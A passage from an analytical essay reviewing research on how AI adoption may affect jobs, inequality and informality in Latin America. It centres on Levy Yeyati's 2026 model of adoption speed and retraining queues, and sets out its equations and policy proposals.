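Exposure indices describe jobs, not what happens to people afterwards, so they cannot be used to test Levy Yeyati's point about missing benefits. Ciaschi and colleagues came closer to testing it with a simulation for seven countries. They assumed, rather than forecast, that AI displaces 10 percent of workers, and they spread the losses across occupations according to each one's size and exposure. The simulation leaves out new jobs and productivity gains.

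If all displaced workers become unemployed and earn nothing, average labour income falls by 11.5 percent, and the share of workers earning below the poverty line rises from 9.8 to 19.9 percent. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, rises from 0.415 to 0.476. If they all find informal work instead, average earnings fall by less than 3 percent and the share below the poverty line rises only to 10.9 percent. The difference supports Levy Yeyati's concern about income protection, since people without benefits can least afford to stay unemployed. The informal scenario is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the newcomers do not lower the earnings of people already in informal work.

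The effect on inequality also depends on who receives the wages that firms save. In a separate simulation, Brambilla and colleagues assumed that the workers affected by automation lose a quarter of their earnings, while the richest 1 percent gain an amount equal to the full wages of the replaced workers. The Gini coefficient for household income then rises from 0.456 to 0.533. Ciaschi and colleagues left out such gains for owners, so their modest estimates of the effect on inequality do not account for the falling labour share that concerns Levy Yeyati.

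### The same job with different tasks

Even among formal workers, people in the same occupation may do different tasks in different countries. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) compared tasks in 46 countries by combining the OECD's PIAAC survey with STEP, a World Bank survey of urban workers in low- and middle-income countries. Workers in poorer countries do fewer non-routine analytical tasks. The researchers measured these tasks with questions about reading and about solving problems that take at least 30 minutes. The gap persists within highly exposed occupations, where people in poorer countries do more manual and routine work.

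To correct for this, they estimated how exposure varies with computer use and with routine manual, analytical and interpersonal tasks. They then predicted each occupation's exposure from the tasks its workers do in a given country. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the exposure ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. Gmyrek and colleagues concluded that standard indices overstate exposure in poorer countries. They did not convert the new scores into a corrected percentage of exposed jobs, so their work does not show how far a figure such as 30 to 40 percent for Latin America should fall.

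Part of the difference may come from the surveys. The questions about tasks differ between STEP and PIAAC, so for the STEP countries Gmyrek and colleagues predicted how much analytical work people do from their answers about computer use. A clerk who analyses paper records would therefore appear to do less analytical work than she does. The STEP data also date from 2012 to 2016, while some of the PIAAC data are from 2023. Offices in the STEP countries have probably acquired more computers since 2016.

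Ciaschi and colleagues found little need to correct the estimates for Chile. They estimated how exposure varied with tasks among American workers and applied the result to Chileans' answers in PIAAC. The predicted exposure of most occupations was broadly similar in both countries. But Chile is one of the richest countries in the region, so this is weak evidence about Bolivia or Honduras. Both findings could be right if the difference in tasks grows as countries get poorer.

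Doing fewer analytical tasks also has a drawback, because these are the tasks where generative AI is most likely to help a worker. The 2026 study by Gmyrek and colleagues also found that people in jobs vulnerable to automation usually have internet access, even in poor countries. By contrast, 15 percent of people worldwide in jobs that AI could improve lack access (66.9 million of the 441.8 million in the sample). The share was "nearly half" in the 2024 study of Latin America, but that study measured computer use at work, which is a much stricter test than having an internet connection, perhaps only on a phone. Slow digitization therefore does little to protect office workers, whose jobs are often among the better ones in a poor country.

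### Is it informality or poverty?

Informal economies are usually poor, so it is hard to tell whether informality or poverty explains a difference in exposure. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, tried to separate the two. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classify 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 countries. It classified each task by whether available technology could take over a meaningful share of the work under local conditions, and whether that technology would replace workers, assist them or possibly do either. This measure is narrower than technical exposure because it takes account of cost, but broader because it covers robots and simple software as well as AI.

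When the model classified tasks based on local conditions instead of those in the United States, 43.2 percent of classifications in low-income countries changed from exposed to not exposed, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries.

Countries with more informality had a smaller share of exposed tasks, as Levy Yeyati's idea of informality as a shield would suggest. But a larger share of their exposed tasks were ones where technology would only replace workers. When Garg and colleagues compared countries at similar income levels, more informality went with a smaller replacement-only share. The original pattern arose because countries with more informality are usually poorer, and exposed tasks in poorer countries are more often replacement-only.

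Garg and colleagues suggest that formalization may raise labour costs faster than productivity, which would strengthen the incentive to replace workers. This follows from the wage condition, since a formal employee costs more in taxes and contributions even if her output stays the same. The result gives Levy Yeyati's shield some support, but only as a correlation between countries. The labels were also generated by a language model and may reflect general assumptions about poor countries. Still, Garg and colleagues found that the country-specific labels predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries, so the labels contain some information about local conditions.

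### Which technology the scores assume

The studies also assume different generations of technology. Scores based on 2023 and 2024 systems predate today's agents, which can carry out long sequences of computer tasks with little supervision. In 2024, Gmyrek and colleagues named agents as one development that could move jobs in the "big unknown" category towards automation or assistance. That category is several times larger than the 2 to 5 percent of jobs they considered at risk of full automation, so their estimate may already be out of date.

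| Study | What it measures | Main result | Technology behind the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brambilla and colleagues, 2022 | Jobs at high automation risk in six countries | 62%, or 16.7% after allowing for tasks within occupations | Expert judgement from 2013 |
| World Bank, 2016 | Jobs that machines could take over in developing countries | Two-thirds, less after allowing for slow adoption | Expert judgement from 2013 |
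| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2024 | Exposure to generative AI and digital access in 22 countries | 2–5% at risk of full automation; nearly half of potential gains blocked | GPT-4, 2023 |
| Ciaschi and colleagues, 2025 | Exposure by type of worker in 14 countries, with simulated job losses | Informal workers less exposed; poverty depends on whether displaced workers find other work | Four indices from 2021–2024, before today's agents |
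| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2026 | Exposure in 135 countries, tasks in 46 | Standard indices overstate exposure in poorer countries | Generative AI as assessed in a 2025 index |
| Garg and colleagues, 2026 | Tasks that technology could feasibly take over in 124 countries | More informality, less exposure; link with replacement reverses at similar incomes | Technology available in 2026, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

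## From how many jobs to how fast: his 2026 model and policy proposals

Technology could change the 30 to 40 percent of jobs estimated to be exposed over five years or over forty, with very different consequences for the people who hold them. By 2025 Levy Yeyati considered the speed of change as important as the number of jobs. According to the Georgetown Americas Institute, he argued at its May 2025 discussion that rapid displacement could overwhelm already fragile labour institutions.

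He also doubted that new jobs would solve the problem. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. He said AI is "substituting the function of a human worker rather than a particular task". He expects AI to take the new jobs too, unless someone can show that they differ from the lost ones. A clerk who no longer had to enter invoices might once have moved to answering customers' questions about them, but a system that reads, writes and calculates can do both. This argument partly conflicts with his view that AI cannot reproduce what people learn through practice, which implies that jobs that depend on experience should remain.

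In the Brookings interview, Levy Yeyati thought firms would take longer than technologists predicted to reorganize production around AI, but by February 2026 he saw signs that the reorganization was beginning. His main example was Project Prometheus, a start-up co-led by Jeff Bezos that planned to raise tens of billions of dollars for a holding company targeting industrial firms disrupted by AI. A fundraising plan is weak evidence of rapid adoption, but it explains why he wanted to model what would happen if adoption were rapid.

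### A queue for retraining

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) sets out that model. Universidad Torcuato Di Tella published it in February 2026 and the IDB in April. In the model, AI eventually automates the same share of jobs, all of them routine, however quickly firms adopt the available technology. Displaced workers retrain for non-routine jobs, but some give up and leave the labour force for good. Any difference in the outcome therefore comes from adoption speed.

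Suppose automation displaces 100 workers and the training system has 12 places a year. If displacement takes ten years, 10 people arrive each year and all of them find a place. If it takes five years, 20 arrive each year, 8 more than the system can train, and 40 people are waiting after year five.

That backlog clears in a little over three years. If no one gives up, the last worker retrains during year nine, sooner than in the slow case. The fast transition does lasting harm only if people give up while they wait. If a tenth of those still waiting at the end of each year leave for good, the fast transition loses about 13 of the 100 workers and the slow one loses none.

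### The equations

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If *a* is the fraction of the eventual automation that has already happened, then

da/dt = κ a (1 − a)

where κ (kappa) is the adoption speed. If automation eventually reaches a share ī of all jobs, the flow of newly displaced workers is

Φ = ī κ a (1 − a)

This flow peaks at īκ/4, when half of the automation has happened, so doubling the speed doubles the peak. The number of people waiting, U, grows with new arrivals and shrinks as people retrain or give up:

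dU/dt = Φ − (ρ + μ) U

Here ρ (rho) is the rate at which waiting workers move into non-routine jobs, which depends on training programmes, labour law and education. The rate at which they leave for good, μ (mu), depends on congestion and on the wage *w* they can expect after retraining:

μ = max(0, μ₀ + α₁q − α₂w), where q = Φ / (ρU)

The ratio *q* compares new arrivals with the number of people completing retraining. All the constants are positive, so people give up faster when arrivals outpace retraining and when non-routine jobs pay badly. Retraining itself lowers that pay:

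w = w₀ [(1 − ī) / L]^(1/σ)

L is the non-routine workforce, which starts at 1 − ī and grows as retrained workers join it. Each person who retrains lowers non-routine wages, which makes retraining slightly less attractive to everyone still waiting. Wages fall less when σ (sigma) is higher, because firms can absorb the newcomers more easily.

The equations differ from the example with 12 places. Levy Yeyati describes retraining capacity as finite, but in his charts 20 percent of the people waiting retrain each year, however many there are. Congestion causes harm only by discouraging people, and *q* is an odd measure of it. For a given number of arrivals, a longer queue lowers *q* because more people are retraining. If arrivals stopped with 40 people still waiting, *q* would be zero, and with the parameters in his charts none of the 40 would give up. People in the model give up because of a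 surge of newcomers, although the paper's explanation emphasizes long queues. Levy Yeyati acknowledges in *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), a sequel about ageing workforces, that *q* can fall while unemployment remains high.

### What faster adoption does

The charts compare a slow and a fast transition in which AI eventually automates 35 percent of jobs. The first row of the table follows from the adoption equation and the second from the formula for peak displacement.

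| | Slow (κ = 0.15) | Fast (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Years for automation to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final extent | 29 | 4 |
| Peak displacement, percent of working-age population per year | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| Final labour force participation, percent | 93.2 | 85.3 |
| Final non-routine wage (start = 100) | 79.6 | 84.6 |

Participation in the model starts at 100 percent, so fast adoption permanently removes about 15 percent of the working-age population from the labor force, and slow adoption removes about 7 percent. Non-routine wages are lower under fast adoption for the first 33 years because retrained workers arrive sooner. After that they are higher because more people have left the labor force, so fewer compete for the remaining jobs. Levy Yeyati warns that wage statistics alone would make the fast transition look beneficial. The abstract of *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), including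 the version on the IDB's page, reverses the order of wages under fast and slow adoption.

Wages fall in both cases partly because of a simplification. The full wage equation includes growth in output, which raises the demand for workers, but Levy Yeyati drops this term because he assumes AI's share of income is small early on. He acknowledges that this exaggerates the fall in wages, the number of people who leave and the case for slowing adoption.

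Levy Yeyati's claim that the labour share falls earlier and further under fast adoption is less secure, because none of his formal propositions establishes it and none of his charts plots the labour share. The closest chart shows cumulative pay in non-routine jobs, which is higher under fast adoption for about 76 years and ends only 0.7 percent lower than under slow adoption. This does not disprove his claim, because the chart omits the pay of routine workers who still have their jobs, and slow adoption keeps more of them employed.

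Other research supports the general point about speed. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that earlier automation spread over four decades, which gave the labour market time to absorb about two-thirds of the shift in demand for workers. In a simulation where AI reaches the same scale by 2030, wages in highly exposed occupations drop sharply and then gradually recover. Workers have trouble escaping the drop because related occupations tend to be exposed too.

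In Levy Yeyati's model, by contrast, people who leave never return, whatever happens to wages. He supports this assumption with research on American areas that faced Chinese import competition, where losses of work and pay lasted more than a decade. This research makes long absences plausible, but a model in which some people returned would show less permanent damage.

### Why the best speed is below the market's

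To find the best speed, Levy Yeyati adds up output over time and subtracts the social costs of unemployment and permanent exit:

W = ∫ e^(−βt) (Y − χ_U U − χ_D D) dt

Y is output, D is the number of people who have left for good, and β reduces the weight of later years. Each person waiting costs χ_U, and each person who has left costs χ_D. Faster adoption brings output gains forward without changing the final amount of automation, so each further increase in speed gains less. The costs of unemployment and exit keep rising, and beyond some speed they outweigh the gains.

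Firms pass that point because each considers only its own profit. An insurer that replaces its claims clerks does not compensate other displaced workers for the extra congestion they face, or the people who never work again. It also does not compensate people already in non-routine jobs, whose wages fall when the clerks join them.

In the charts, the best speed is 0.36, at which automation takes about 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final extent. The market's speed is 0.90, or about 5 years, but this figure is only illustrative. Levy Yeyati takes a range of 0.3 to 0.6 from surveys of actual AI adoption. That range includes his best speed, so on those numbers firms might not be moving too fast.

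The best speed of adoption also depends on the cost he assigns to permanent exit, which he sets at five times the cost of unemployment. For a fuller calibration, he proposes setting this cost to match the observed gap between the market's speed and the best speed. This is circular, because nobody can know the best speed without already knowing the cost. The model gives a good reason why firms might adopt AI too quickly, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how far they exceed the best speed.

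Greater retraining capacity raises the best speed of adoption. With 20 training places a year instead of 12, the five-year transition in the example would leave no backlog. Levy Yeyati therefore wants governments to expand retraining and then let adoption accelerate, instead of protecting workers mainly by holding technology back. Retraining has to expand before displacement peaks, because that is when most people give up. He also favours subsidies for firms that retrain their own staff, because those workers never join the public queue. Governments can also influence the speed of adoption through liability rules, industry-specific standards and the timing of their own purchases.

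It is unclear whether governments can raise ρ very much. In the review of employment programmes that he wrote with Sartorio and others, about a third of the estimated effects were positive and statistically significant. Adding training places would therefore not necessarily move more people into work, and the design of the training may matter as much as the number of places.

In an extension of the model, firms also create new non-routine tasks, which support wages and allow faster adoption. But his Georgetown argument implies that AI may take over those tasks too. It also casts doubt on the basic model, which assumes that non-routine work stays safe over the period it covers. If generative AI competes with workers on sophisticated tasks, as he has argued since 2024, some of the people in the queue will be programmers or accountants, and some of the jobs they hope to enter will be shrinking.

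### Applying the model to Latin America

Levy Yeyati takes the model's ranges for routine work and retraining from OECD data, and its range for adoption speed from surveys by McKinsey and Stanford's AI Index. Because the model is not calibrated to Latin America, its participation figures are not forecasts for Argentina or Peru.

If the model were adapted, weaker training systems would probably lower the best speed and a younger workforce would probably raise it. In the ageing model, Levy Yeyati assumes that older workers complete retraining at 60 percent of the rate of younger ones and give up more readily, much as he doubted in 2018 that many 40-year-olds would retrain. The best speed is about 0.35 when three-quarters of displaced workers are young and about 0.24 when 35 percent are. The ageing model also uses OECD-style parameters.

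*Too Fast to Adjust* mentions informal work only as an example of what people might do after leaving the labour force. Official statistics, however, count a street vendor as employed, so a Latin American country could go through the transition he describes with little change in measured participation.

In the model, easy access to informal work would also lead more workers to abandon retraining, because they do so when leaving seems better than staying. That favours slower adoption. But each exit would do less harm, because the person would still earn something, and that favours faster adoption. Without figures for the region, it is impossible to tell which effect is larger.

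### When displaced workers take informal jobs

In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) model a typical Latin American economy where half of all workers are informal. Formal firms use imported AI, machinery and employees, while informal firms use only labour. People can move freely between the two sectors and earn the same wage in both. The model has no unemployment or retraining queue, so anyone who loses formal work and keeps working does so informally.

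Whether cheaper AI displaces formal workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace employees with AI. An elasticity of 1.5 means that when AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 1.5 percent more AI per worker. In the full model, formal employment falls only when the elasticity exceeds about 1.35. The threshold would be 1 based on the technology alone, but cheaper AI also lets formal firms expand and invest. If consumers switch easily between formal and informal goods, the threshold rises to about 1.88.

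Montes-Rojas and his colleagues simulate a 1 percent fall in the price of AI. At an elasticity of 1.5, formal employment declines very slightly over five years, while informal employment grows several times as much. Most of the additional informal work therefore comes from people working longer hours as wages rise, and only a small part from displaced formal workers. At an elasticity of 0.8, where AI complements workers, both kinds of employment grow.

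Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly estimated this elasticity for AI in Latin America. They compare their simulated decline in formal employment with a range based on de Souza's Brazilian study. But de Souza found that employment grew in more exposed occupations, so the comparison does little to show that the higher elasticity is realistic.

If displaced workers do take informal jobs, they will need a different kind of income support. Montes-Rojas and colleagues warn that traditional unemployment insurance may miss the people most affected because it covers only formal workers.

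The two models make opposite assumptions about how easily displaced workers recover. Levy Yeyati's discouraged workers can never return, while workers in the dual labour market can go back to formal jobs as soon as firms want them and lose no pay in the meantime. Most displaced Latin American workers probably fall between these extremes, with lower earnings and uncertain prospects of returning. Neither model shows how many would eventually return, and the dual model has only one representative household, so it cannot show which workers gain or lose.

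### What he proposes

Levy Yeyati wants training to focus on skills that complement AI, especially practical experience and judgement. He told El Cronista in 2026 that Argentina was debating labour reform without specifically discussing job training. He thinks more than half of informal or independent workers cannot do what the market demands, so an employer cannot simply tell them to start working with AI. He said Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American countries with government policies on the subject.

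He also supports learning and employment records, which document what people have learned and done at work. In the Brookings interview he argued that they help employers judge workers' abilities and could be especially useful in labour markets divided between formal and informal jobs. A mechanic who learned the trade in an unregistered workshop may be as capable as one with a diploma but have no way to prove it.

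The IDB's *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) recommends similar records, and notes that in most countries employment records are fragmented and inaccessible to workers. It also recommends apprenticeships and subsidies for early-career jobs, because AI may automate the simple tasks that give beginners experience. Records will be hardest to establish for informal workers, whom they would help most, because employers who hide workers from the authorities have little reason to certify their work.

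At Georgetown, Levy Yeyati called for stronger safety nets, more flexible labour regulation and portable benefits, which stay with workers when they change jobs. By the logic of his later model, income support during retraining would make people less likely to give up. Portable benefits alone would not help someone who has never had benefits, so governments would also need to decide who pays for informal workers' benefits. He wanted countries to measure the quality of new jobs as well as the number lost. He opposed a "wait-and-see" approach because skills and institutions take time to build.

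His pension proposal deals more directly with people who have no record of contributions. He told El Cronista that governments were avoiding the question of where people's income would come from as paid hours decline. About 15 years earlier, in a paper for the Argentine think tank CIPPEC, he had proposed a universal allowance for older adults, modelled on New Zealand's. Everyone would receive the same amount, so years of informal work or unemployment would not reduce it. He expects many Argentines to object because they prefer pensions linked to contributions. A displaced 45-year-old would also not receive the allowance until old age, so it could not replace retraining or income support.
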